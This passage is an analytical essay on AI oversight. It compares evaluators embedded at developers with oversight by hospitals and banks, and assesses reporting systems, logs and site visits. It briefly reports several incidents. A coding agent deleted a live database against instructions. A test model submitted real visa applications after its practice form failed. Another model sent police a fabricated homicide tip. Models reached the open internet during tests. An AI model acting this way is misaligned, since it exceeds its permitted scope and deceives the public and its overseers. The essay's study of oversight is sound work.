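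Examiners further away may have learned less about the banks, or the banks may have expected less trouble from them. Either explanation implies that closeness had helped. But bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks over Anthropic, and their presence can restrain a bank because the regulator may act on what they see. Embedded evaluators can only publish their findings or persuade someone inside the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

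The comparison with banks is also imperfect because AI developers sell their models to thousands of organisations, where many of the harmful decisions are made. A bank makes its own loans, so an examiner inside it is close to the decisions that can do harm. To observe decisions made with AI as closely, an evaluator would have to work inside an organisation that uses the model, such as a bank assessing loan applicants, rather than at the company that trained it.

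### Near the training run, far from the ward

Every evaluator in the table works at a company that trains models. This puts them close to information that hospitals and regulators cannot easily get: what a training run rewarded, what a model did during internal use, and which alarms staff ignored. These companies are the right place to look for a model that deceives its developer. Apollo Research's four questions for OpenAI are all about subversion, and Transluce is examining tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

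An evaluator at the model's developer could test how well the model copies a list of medicines into a letter, and would probably find that it does so well. But the evaluator would not know that one hospital keeps warfarin on a separate form, and so would not notice that it was missing from the letter. In Groningen, where Epic had built the tool on OpenAI's model, an evaluator at OpenAI would have been two organisations away from the ward.

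An equivalent at deployers might place two outsiders in a hospital for a couple of weeks, with permission to read patients' records, the tool's drafts and its settings. They would compare letters with the ward's own forms and ask the pharmacist why a draft needed changing. Then they would ask the records team why the drug was missing from the main list. The hospital could remove patients' details from their report but could not block it. The outsiders would also need the right to question the tool's developer, because only the developer knows which parts of the record the tool reads.

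Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators take a developer's safety claims one at a time and try to verify or refute them, a method that would suit this work. A developer of summary tools might claim that every draft lists all of a patient's current medicines. An evaluator at the developer would test that claim on sample records, and it would pass if those records kept every drug on the main list. It would fail for the first patient on warfarin at the hospital that records the drug on a separate form. The placing machine likewise passed its laboratory tests, which used green boards.

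Placing evaluators with users is difficult because there are so many sites. A handful of companies train the leading models, but the hospitals that use one summary tool may number in the hundreds. Apollo Research's pilot takes six people four months, or 24 person-months. A hospital visit by two people for two weeks takes about one person-month, so the same effort would cover 24 hospitals. Suppose a visit always reveals a fault if the hospital is affected. If the fault affects one hospital in ten, the chance of finding it is 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%. If it affects only one hospital out of 200, the chance is 24 ÷ 200, or 12%.

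Visits would therefore reveal common local faults well but rare ones poorly. Evaluators would not need to visit every hospital. Once they have seen a separate dosing form at one hospital, they can ask the other 176 about it, which costs far less than visiting them. They could also choose hospitals with unusual records systems instead of selecting them at random.

Ideally, one evaluation organisation would have a team at the developer and another in hospitals, just as the computer manufacturer had people in both its laboratories and its factories. The hospital team would report that warfarin was missing, and the team at the developer would check whether the tool had ever received a record of it.

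Accenture comes closer to this than the other evaluators. It helps businesses and governments use AI in many industries, and Anthropic says Accenture will bring that perspective to evaluating the models. Under a partnership that Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude to help companies move from trials to full use. Some of those people presumably work inside banks and insurers, and see where the model fits badly with a customer's records or procedures.

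A general understanding of how companies use AI would help Faculty's team choose better tests, which might include records with a drug in an unexpected place. But the specific facts belong to the customers. A consultant who learned that a bank's loan summaries left out certain debts would probably need the bank's permission to tell colleagues at Anthropic, and the bank might prefer that nobody knew. The consultant's job is also to make the system work, not to judge whether the bank should be using it, and Accenture has a commercial interest in that judgment because it sells the deployment.

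Contracts could change some of this. Accenture could ask customers to let its consultants report faults without naming the customer, and could give the evaluators at Anthropic the right to follow up those faults on site. But Anthropic's announcement describes a team with deployment experience that tests models and safeguards at the developer, while the people who compare this morning's letter with the dosing form still work for the hospital.

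## The case for oversight by the organisations that use AI

The hospital's staff can already tell whether a discharge letter is right for their ward, which is a reason to make the hospital responsible for overseeing the tool. In *Don't just aim for Frontier Labs*, Delcourt (2026) argues that every organisation using AI needs people competent to judge its safety. Delcourt, who works in cybersecurity, wrote for safety specialists who assume they should join a leading AI developer. The paper calls this assumption a "factory-gate fallacy", the belief that safety is finished where a product is made.

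On this view, safety depends on both the system and where it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, had already argued that, with a few exceptions, studying the model alone cannot settle questions about safety. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a legitimate business from a scam. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that many safeguards belong in the product or the workplace, but argues that others belong in the model and that deciding which takes skill.

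At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), the engineer Missy Cummings described how the driverless car company Cruise expanded to San Francisco without training its cars enough on articulated buses. She concluded that nobody should assume a system built for one setting will work in another.

Delcourt takes part of the argument from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that accidents in complex systems come mainly from failures to control how the parts interact. Many of those interactions exist only once the system is running. In the warfarin case, the letter was wrong even though the dosing form and the tool each worked as designed.

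Another part of the case comes from Jens Rasmussen, who studied how organisations under pressure to save money and effort drift towards unsafe habits without anyone deciding to. A doctor might check every draft letter carefully in the first month and skim them by the sixth. Delcourt points out that the developer can see the prompts but not this change in how people work.

### Nine industries

Delcourt's main evidence is that nine older industries expect the operator of a dangerous product to have its own safety skills. The industries are cybersecurity, finance, aviation, cars, medicines, medical devices, nuclear and chemical plants, food, and a group that combines shipping, railways and fire safety. An airline must run a formal safety-management system even though Boeing or Airbus built its aircraft. Hospitals help report the side effects of drugs because clinical trials cannot include every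 kind of patient or combination of medicines.

The comparison makes it hard to argue that an organisation using AI can leave safety entirely to its supplier. It is less useful for deciding how to divide the work, because manufacturers in these industries also have heavy duties, such as those for software configuration in civil aviation. The existence of a rule also doesn't show that it prevented accidents, and Delcourt doesn't compare accident rates with and without such rules.

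Delcourt also cites a 2026 survey by Sinch, a communications company, of 2,527 business decision-makers. Among organisations using AI agents to communicate with customers, 74% had shut down or withdrawn an agent, compared with 81% of those with the most mature governance. Delcourt infers that well-governed organisations notice failures that others miss. That is plausible, but some of these organisations may have improved their governance after a bad failure, and others may run more agents.

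One of Delcourt's cases supports shared oversight better than oversight by users alone. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a customer's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though the customer had told it to change nothing without permission. A more experienced customer would have kept the agent away from the live database instead of relying on an instruction. But Replit then separated test databases from live ones, which protected customers who had never heard of the problem.

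Delcourt concedes several points to the developers' side. Interpretability research needs access to a model's internals, and whoever operates the computers that train and run models must secure them. Developers can also see patterns of attack across all their customers, although they lose much of that view when customers reach a model through another company's cloud. Delcourt accepts that developers' safeguards are indispensable for stopping models from helping with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, since no user organisation could undo the damage. Delcourt thinks these tasks are a small share of safety work and that most of it belongs near the place of use, but does not measure the shares.

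To keep the burden on small organisations reasonable, Delcourt proposes three levels of staffing:

- A system that affects fewer than 1,000 people a week needs one part-time owner who can halt it, with access to a second reviewer.
- A system that affects between 1,000 and 1 million people a week needs a named team with full-time staff.
- Anything larger, and any critical infrastructure, needs an owner, a separate team of validators and internal auditors, all independent of one another.

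A hospital that produces 10,000 discharge letters a year affects about 192 patients a week, so under the scheme it would need only the part-time owner. The 200 hospitals together produce about 38,500 letters a week, which would put the same tool in the middle level if anyone counted the total. Because the scheme is based on the number of people affected and ignores how badly each could be hurt, a hospital would do better to start from the worst harm a wrong letter could cause.

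### How banks check models they did not build

American banks have long experience of judging other companies' models. In April 2011, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and another federal regulator issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. It defined a model as a method that turns data into numerical estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. It warned that a model could cause harm because it contained errors, or because a bank used a sound model for the wrong purpose or misunderstood its limits.

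The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), another regulator's version of the same text, explains that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the people who built the model and when the bank's pay and culture support criticism. They need enough technical knowledge to analyse the model, and enough authority and support from management for the bank to act on their findings. The staff who control model risk should be able to restrict a model's use.

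According to the guidance, the people who used a model every day had valuable knowledge of the business, but they might not object to the model if changing it was expensive or if its mistakes were in their favour. A loan officer paid per loan has little reason to question a model that approves too many. Banks therefore needed critics from outside the business line that used the model. The equivalent in a hospital would be to have someone other than the doctors who save time with the tool decide whether it is good enough.

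A model bought from a vendor needed the same validation as one the bank had built. Vendors were supposed to explain the model's design and intended use, supply test results, and say where its use might be problematic. The bank then had to test its own use of the model. If it could not see the code, it could rely more on benchmarking (comparing the model with an alternative) and sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output responds). It was also expected to compare the model's predictions with what happened to its own customers.

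Suppose a bank in a fishing town uses a vendor's model to lend to 1,000 seasonal workers. The model predicts 80 defaults in a year, but only 30 borrowers default. The bank's validators then test the model on invented pairs of applicants with the same annual income, one paid evenly through the year and the other paid over six months. The model gives the seasonal worker a much worse score. The validators now know enough to adjust the scores or stop using the model for these borrowers, even though they haven't seen its code. However, the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

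In this division of work, the bank needs the vendor to explain how it built the model and what data it used. If the vendor disclosed that it had trained the model only on people with monthly salaries, the bank could suspect the problem before making any loans. The vendor needs little from the bank unless it intends to correct the model. It would then want the invented pairs and the default figures, which are easy to send even if explaining the town's economy would take a long time. A bank could also hire outside reviewers, but the FDIC told banks to weigh the extra time reviewers would need to understand their data and systems.

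By the time Delcourt wrote, regulators had replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies on 17 April 2026 and known as SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge. It also recognises that a similar model may present different risks at two banks, which is close to Delcourt's own argument. In other respects it is a weaker precedent:

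- It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from managing models badly.
- It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- It no longer calls for a review of each model at least once a year, and it leaves out the warning about users who do not challenge results that suit them.
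- It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as new and rapidly changing.

The last exclusion removes most of the systems that worry Delcourt. Even the 2011 guidance defined models as producing numerical output, so it would not have counted a tool that drafts letters as a model. It did, however, advise banks to keep rigorous control over more qualitative methods. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers must work out many of the problems of AI agents for themselves.

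Regulators have paid attention to those systems. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a planned request for information about banks' use of AI. By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions that examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers of risk. Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners could use their existing tools.

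The OCC (2026) also has a framework for examiners that covers AI agents and uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. It includes sections on suppliers, testing and independent challenge. Under this arrangement, the examiner judges how well the bank assesses its own AI system. The examiner can ask whether anyone at the bank has compared predictions with results, and what the bank did when the two differed, without knowing every local fact about seasonal workers.

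Bank supervision has a gap that would matter if hospitals adopted the same approach. SR 26-2 defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. A model that wrongly refuses creditworthy people may cost the bank little, and those people would have to rely on other laws. A hospital that measured only its own losses could likewise be satisfied with a tool that harmed patients, especially if the tool saved time and nobody traced the harm to a letter.

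### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

In a well-known case from medicine, a hospital tested a developer's product on its own patients and got a much worse result. Epic, the records company whose summary tool the Groningen hospital used, also sold a model that estimated a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) examined the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

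One measure of such a model is how often it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues obtained 0.63.

Ward staff would notice the difference in the alarms. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so about seven in eight alarms were false. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, two-thirds of all cases. Doctors had also recognised many of the cases it caught, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time.

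Part of the gap came from what each side counted as a prediction. When Wong and colleagues also included scores from the three hours after sepsis began, their result rose from 0.63 to 0.80, within Epic's range. A high score at that point may reflect tests and treatment that doctors have already ordered. It is accurate but comes too late to be of much use. Epic's figures were not necessarily wrong by its own definition, but a hospital deciding whether to switch on an alarm needed to know how well the scores predicted sepsis before it began.

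Michigan Medicine could judge the model by comparing its scores with patients' records, without knowing how Epic had calculated the scores, but it would have needed Epic's help to improve the model. Epic later revised the product and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it, the health news site STAT reported in 2022. This moved some of the development to the hospitals, which had the local information. Training on local data also gave each hospital a slightly different model, so one hospital's test became a less reliable guide to how the model would perform at another.

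The study tested an older statistical model at one health system, so it cannot show how well present AI tools work. The reason for testing locally still applies, but many hospitals were slow to act on it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) draws on a 2023 survey in which 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested it for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have done so. If local testing is the main safeguard, patients at poorer hospitals will have less protection.

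Tools that write text are harder to test than a sepsis alarm. A hospital can check the alarm against the patient's later diagnosis, but it can't automatically check its database to learn that a letter should have mentioned warfarin. Someone has to compare the letter with the full record, which even the raters in Groningen did not have.

The amount of testing required depends on the fault. If 3% of patients take warfarin, a random sample of 100 letters has a 95% chance of including at least one letter about a patient who takes it, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.95. A reviewer who checks each letter against the dosing form would find the omission. A pharmacist who knows about the form could choose five warfarin patients and find it in an hour. If a fault appears once in 50,000 letters, the same sample has a 0.2% chance of including a case. Local testing can therefore find problems specific to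 a hospital with little work, but it is very unlikely to find rare faults in the model.

### Dividing the work with the developer

A law or contract can give the developer and the deployer separate oversight duties. Von Hippel's work on task partitioning suggests dividing these duties so that neither side constantly needs facts that only the other holds.

Cloud computing, in which companies rent computers and storage from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, divides responsibility most neatly. Under its "shared responsibility" model, the provider secures the cloud itself, including the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer secures what it puts in the cloud. The provider is at fault if a thief steals a disk from the data centre, but a hospital is at fault if it lets anyone open a folder of its patient records. Delcourt quotes the Cloud Security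 Alliance's principle that a customer can delegate the work of managing a risk but not accountability for it.

This division needs little consultation because each side already knows most of what it needs to do its job. The hospital knows which records are private and who should read them, and the provider knows how its machines work. The provider mainly has to explain what each setting does, and it can write that down once for all its customers. But customers sometimes misread settings, and after a break-in they may need the provider's logs to find out what happened.

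An AI developer cannot describe its product as exactly as a storage provider can. The provider can promise that strangers will not be able to open a private folder. The developer of a summary tool can say which parts of the record the tool reads, but it cannot guarantee that the summary will include every drug listed there. The hospital needs to know how often omissions occur and in what kinds of record, but the developer may not know this until it sees records from similar hospitals. The cloud model therefore suits the fixed parts of an AI product, such as access rights and data connections, better than the AI model's behaviour.

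The EU AI Act divides duties between the developer and the deployer for systems it classes as high-risk. The developer must assess the system and supply instructions for its use. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, most of which depend on something the developer knows.

| Deployer's main duties under Article 26 | What the deployer needs from the developer |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | Instructions that anticipate the deployer's situation |
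| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | An account of how the system tends to fail |
| Ensure that input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them | A list of the data the system reads |
| Monitor the system, and report and suspend it if it may present a risk | The level of performance to expect |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them | Access to any logs on the developer's servers |

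The Act addresses many of these needs by requiring the developer's instructions to describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and the data it requires. Instructions work well for facts the developer knows to be important, but they would not have helped with the yellow circuit boards. The duty on input data has a similar weakness. If the instructions don't list what the tool reads, a hospital could supply correct and complete records without knowing that the tool ignores one of the hospital's forms.

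Deployers have a duty to report information in the other direction, but only once someone at the deployer has recognised the risk. The law does not require the kind of test that would have exposed the problems with the sepsis model.

Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a hospital buys a general tool for summarising notes and uses it to rank emergency patients by urgency, a use the Act classes as high-risk. The hospital would then have to meet the requirements that normally apply to the developer of a triage system, including the technical documentation and the assessment before use.

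The rule makes sense because the hospital chose the dangerous purpose, perhaps without the developer knowing. But it is hard for the hospital to comply, since it must document a system that somebody else built. The original developer has to cooperate and provide the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited turning the system into a high-risk one. A cautious developer can put that prohibition in every contract, and a hospital that ignores it will take on the developer's duties without the developer's understanding of the system. This should discourage hospitals from repurposing tools, which may be what lawmakers wanted.

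These high-risk duties have been postponed. They now start in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as some medical devices. Until then, a hospital that wants a list of the data a tool reads, or notice before the model changes, has to negotiate for it. A large hospital group can probably get such terms, but a small hospital may have to accept the standard contract.

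A sensible contract for the discharge-summary tool would require the developer to list every part of the record the tool reads and to announce any change to the tool or its model. The hospital's pharmacists would list every place where the hospital records a drug, compare the two lists and notice that the warfarin form is missing from the developer's. They would then check the tool's letters for a few patients whose drugs appear in unusual places, and repeat the check whenever either side changed something. None of this would require the developer to learn how the wards work or the pharmacists to understand the model. If the model left out a drug it had received, the hospital could invent a patient record that reproduced the error and send it to the developer to rerun.

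## How much of the knowledge survives a written report

Oversight by the developer or a public body depends on passing what people learn about an AI system to someone who has never seen it in use. If reports and logs contain most of that knowledge, a central overseer can judge hundreds of deployments from one office. Otherwise, somebody has to visit the sites, or the people already working there have to oversee the system.

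Knowledge of the missing warfarin could be lost at several points. On a Saturday, nobody notices the omission, and when the woman returns with a clot, nobody connects it with the software. On a weekday, the pharmacist may correct the draft and move on without telling anyone, or may report "warfarin missing from letter" without mentioning the dosing form, which the developer needs to know about. A quicker reporting form might persuade a busy pharmacist to report the error, but it cannot help when nobody notices the omission.

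### Failures that nobody recognises

In 2026, for example, a model under test at Anthropic sent 20 visa applications to a live government website. Hoefer describes how the practice copy of the form failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It sent one application in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

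The department had 20 incomplete applications and processed none of them. They were on a public website, where people presumably make mistakes on forms every day. The one in May gave officials no reason to suspect an AI model. The 19 in August might have looked odd together, but officials would still have needed a way to trace them to a company's test.

Anthropic had transcripts of the model's actions but discovered the incidents only in late September, about four months after the first application. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that transcript reviews revealed the wider pattern. Anthropic told the State Department on October 8. If someone had read the May transcript in May, Anthropic might have prevented the other 19 applications.

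A public body that relied on reports from affected organisations would probably have heard nothing about this failure. But Anthropic's records already contained the evidence, so nobody had to visit the State Department to find it. The episode therefore supports central oversight through logs, as long as someone reads them. It was also an easy case, because the mistake was visible in the model's actions. In the warfarin case, the log looks fine, and the evidence of the mistake is on a form in the hospital.

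The false tip that another Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July shows how a safeguard can hide a failure. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "someone matching the description" near the scene of an unsolved killing, although the web page gave no description. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that a spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives. The filter kept the detectives from wasting time, but it also kept the tip from the people most likely to find it suspicious.

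People may also stop noticing failures in a system they use every day. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the most serious failures of AI in ordinary work are often plausible enough for an organisation to treat them as normal. Each satisfactory result encourages users to rely on the system a little more, whether or not it deserves it. The paper is a perspective and doesn't measure how common this is. If they are right, an investigator who visits a ward and only interviews the staff will miss the same failures as the staff, so the investigator would also have to compare the system's output with the records.

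Some failures are invisible in any single case. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it. No doctor could report this from one patient, and a visitor watching consultations for a day would not see it. Someone has to collect the predictions and outcomes, which may be easier to do centrally.

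### Harm that staff leave unreported

The best evidence on unreported failures comes from hospitals, where researchers can compare staff reports with the same patients' medical records. These studies cover medical harm in general, not harm from AI specifically.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm to patients at three large American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Reviewers looked through each patient's record for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. When they found one, they checked whether medical care had harmed the patient, and a doctor had to approve their conclusion. They found 354 harmful events among 795 patients. An automatic check of the codes that hospitals assign at discharge found 35, and the hospitals'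 voluntary reporting systems contained four.

*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Risberg and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison in Sweden. A third comparison, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), used a nationally representative sample. The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS) first identified harmful events among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and then asked their hospitals for any reports of those events.

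| Study | Patients | Share of harmful events that staff had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues | 795 at three US hospitals, October 2004 | 1% |
| Rutberg and colleagues | 20 a month at one Swedish hospital, 2009–2012 | 6% |
| HHS Office of Inspector General | A national sample of US Medicare patients, October 2008 | 14% |

These percentages probably overstate how many mistakes staff conceal or ignore. Classen and colleagues counted harm whether or not anyone could have prevented it, and a nurse who sees a known side effect of a drug may reasonably think there is nothing to report. But the studies included only events that injured someone. Staff may have even less reason to report an AI error that a pharmacist corrects before it injures anyone.

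The Medicare study also asked hospital administrators why reports were missing. Out of every 100 harmful events, staff reported 14. The administrators thought that staff had not seen another 61 as something to report, and that the remaining 25 were of a kind staff usually did report. So staff reported only 14 of the 39 events of a kind they considered reportable, or about 36%. But most of the missing reports, 61 out of 86, were missing because of what staff believed the reporting system was for.

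Hospitals also did not act on every report. Of 40 reported events that the HHS Office of Inspector General examined, hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy after five. Staff responsible for patient safety never had access to information about a quarter of the events. These reports were internal to each hospital, and a national body would receive only those that the hospital passed on.

A low reporting rate matters less for a fault that keeps recurring. If each occurrence has a 14% chance of producing a report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is about 78% after ten occurrences (1 − 0.86¹⁰) and about 95% after 20. A hospital that writes 300 letters a year for patients on warfarin would almost certainly report the omission at some point. A central body could then learn about most recurring faults while missing most individual failures.

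This calculation is weak because it assumes that each failure is reported or missed independently of the others. If staff think of adding a missing drug as ordinary editing, they will not report the omission, however often it happens. The administrators' answers suggest that this is common, since most unreported events were of kinds that staff did not see as reportable. Under-reporting can therefore hide a whole type of failure.

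### What 943 reports left out

A report may not explain what went wrong. Babic and colleagues checked 823 medical devices that use AI against the FDA's main database of device problems and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Most of the devices had no reports, and two products, a machine for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943. Those two weren't necessarily the worst, because their makers may have been more conscientious about reporting, and the database doesn't record how often people used each device.

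*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, another analysis of AI devices, found that the FDA had received reports of harm or malfunction for only 5.2% of them, while 5.8% had been recalled. Manufacturers must therefore have recalled at least a few devices for which nobody had filed a report, because of problems that came to light outside the reporting system.

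None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. About 32% lacked the event date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices in general. These gaps matter more for AI because a system that works well in one place may fail with different patients or staff. An engineer who does not know where a drug went missing cannot ask the staff there how they record prescriptions.

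Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to fill the gaps. The maker of the glucose monitor wrote that one user "refused to troubleshoot", and another never answered repeated messages. A hospital that depends on a tool would have more reason to reply than a customer annoyed with a device, though its staff would be busier.

The categories in the database were unreliable too. Two events were classed as deaths, but the text of both reports indicated that the device had not been responsible. In another case, a heart test gave a patient a false negative result. The company recorded an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made a mistake and the software had worked correctly. Someone counting categories would have blamed the software. The case still involved the product, though, because the analyst was part of the service that produced the result.

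This is good evidence that the reports were incomplete, but it doesn't show how many were useless. A report could include or omit the fact that explains a failure, whether or not the date and other boxes were filled in. The circuit-board engineers had to see almost every problem in person to understand it. Software is easier to examine from a distance, so written reports probably explain a larger share of AI failures, but nobody can infer that share from the number of empty boxes.

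### Estimating what everyone missed

Comparing two incomplete searches is a way to estimate how many failures both missed. Suppose staff in a group of hospitals report 40 failures of an AI tool over three months. Separately, visiting investigators review the same period and find 30. Twelve failures appear on both lists, so together the searches found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures.

The investigators found 12 of the 40 failures that staff had reported, or 30%. If they were equally good at finding failures that staff had not reported, the 30 failures they found in all are 30% of the total. The estimated total is therefore 40 × 30 / 12 = 100, which leaves 42 that both searches missed.

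This estimate depends on the two searches being independent, meaning that a failure on one list is no more or less likely than any other to appear on the second. In practice, some failures are easy for everyone to find. Suppose the hospitals really had 200 failures, of which 40 were obvious and 160 were hidden:

| Type of failure | Number | Staff report | Investigators find | Expected on both lists |
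|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 60%, or 24 | 45%, or 18 | 10.8 |
| Hidden | 160 | 10%, or 16 | 7.5%, or 12 | 1.2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula would again give 100, half the true number. The formula will also leave out any failures that neither search can find.

The estimate can also be too high. If the investigators deliberately visited wards that reported little, the overlap might fall to six and the estimate would rise to 200, even if the true number were 100. Poor reports can also raise the estimate, because two descriptions without a date or location may be impossible to match. If the hospitals missed four of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise to 150. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily make the overlap nine or 15, which would give an estimate of 133 or 80.

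The formula is hard to apply to the hospital studies. The counts that Classen and colleagues give for their three methods add up to exactly the combined total of 393, so either no event appeared on more than one list, or the total counts some events more than once. If there was no overlap, the formula would require dividing by zero, and we could safely conclude only that the methods find very different things.

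### Cheaper ways to move the facts

Supporters of central oversight can reply that these studies describe bad reporting systems, most of them from before modern AI. Better forms are one improvement. After the Medicare study, the watchdog recommended giving hospitals a list of events to report, which addresses the most common reason events went unreported. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to update its reporting system to suit AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers also submit updates every three months when they significantly change a device's training data or the conditions of its use. These updates could provide a warning before anybody was hurt. But the people who write a reporting form can ask only about facts that someone already suspects are important,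 so they would not have asked about the dosing form until one hospital had discovered the problem.

Automatic checks do not depend on staff remembering to report, but they vary widely in how much harm they detect. At one of their three hospitals, Classen and colleagues compared two methods that search discharge codes. One identified 5.8% of the patients who had suffered harm. The other, which used many more codes, identified 46.6% but also wrongly flagged about 10% of unharmed patients. Among 1,000 patients of whom a third had suffered harm, the second method would correctly flag about 155 and wrongly flag about 66. It used data the hospital already had and found far more of the harmed patients than voluntary reporting did.

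AI has since made it much cheaper to read free text. At the price per conversation of Anthropic's Clio, a model could read all 943 device reports for less than 50 cents, although Babic and colleagues wrote in 2025 that analysing the descriptions in such reports was not yet feasible on a large scale. In 2026, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, more than any team of visiting investigators could search, to find four models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

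Reading the reports is therefore no longer what takes the most work. An AI system can detect that 30 differently worded reports describe the same symptom, or that a report's category contradicts its text, but it cannot extract a fact that the writer left out. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, in a letter about the models that had reached the internet, asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Records written by AI agents can also be false, even when they describe the agents' own beliefs or actions.

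A more promising use of AI might be to ask questions while the facts are fresh. When the pharmacist adds warfarin to a draft, the software could ask where the hospital had recorded it. Answering would take a few seconds and send the developer both the failure and its probable explanation. Less knowledge would be lost because people reported nothing or left out details, though this would not help with the Saturday letter, which nobody corrected.

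### Comparing reports, logs and visits

Researchers could settle the disagreement by using reports, logs and site visits to study the same deployments and comparing the findings. *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital* did part of this in one intensive care unit, combining a staff survey, a review of patients' records and staff's own incident reports. A study of AI would have to add the system's logs and test whether each source can be used to explain failures, not just detect them.

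Suppose 20 hospitals use the same discharge-summary tool for three months. Staff report problems as usual, while the tool saves its inputs, drafts and every correction. Investigators then visit each hospital and compare 200 discharge letters with the patients' full records, including any separate forms. At half an hour per letter, the 4,000 letters would take 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. The investigators should not see the reports or logs beforehand, or they would tend to find the same failures. They should also come after the three months are over, because their presence might remind staff to report.

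A separate team would try to find the failures and explain their causes using only the reports and logs. The investigators on site would do the same with access to the hospitals' staff and records. To decide which explanation was right, the developer or the hospital would make the repair that each team recommended and see whether the failure stopped.

If the team working from documents correctly explained 80 out of 100 known failures, a central body could oversee the tool and send inspectors only for the rest. If the team explained only 20, most of the work would have to take place at the hospitals. But the success rate might differ greatly by cause. Logs should be much more useful when the model received a drug and left it out than when the drug never reached the model, so the study would have to report the two kinds of omission separately.

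## Whether overseers close to the system are able and free to judge it

Even if site visits reveal far more than written reports do, that alone would not settle who should oversee an AI system. The doctor who signed the Saturday letter was as close to the tool as anyone, but did not notice the missing drug. A pharmacist who notices such an error may have no power to suspend the tool, and a hospital that knows about it may prefer to tell nobody. Evaluators inside a developer may depend on the company for the access they need to do their work.

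### What oversight asks of a user

OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025 and assured users that "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and users could stop it at any point. Passi and Singh object in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that a pause button does not help people who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

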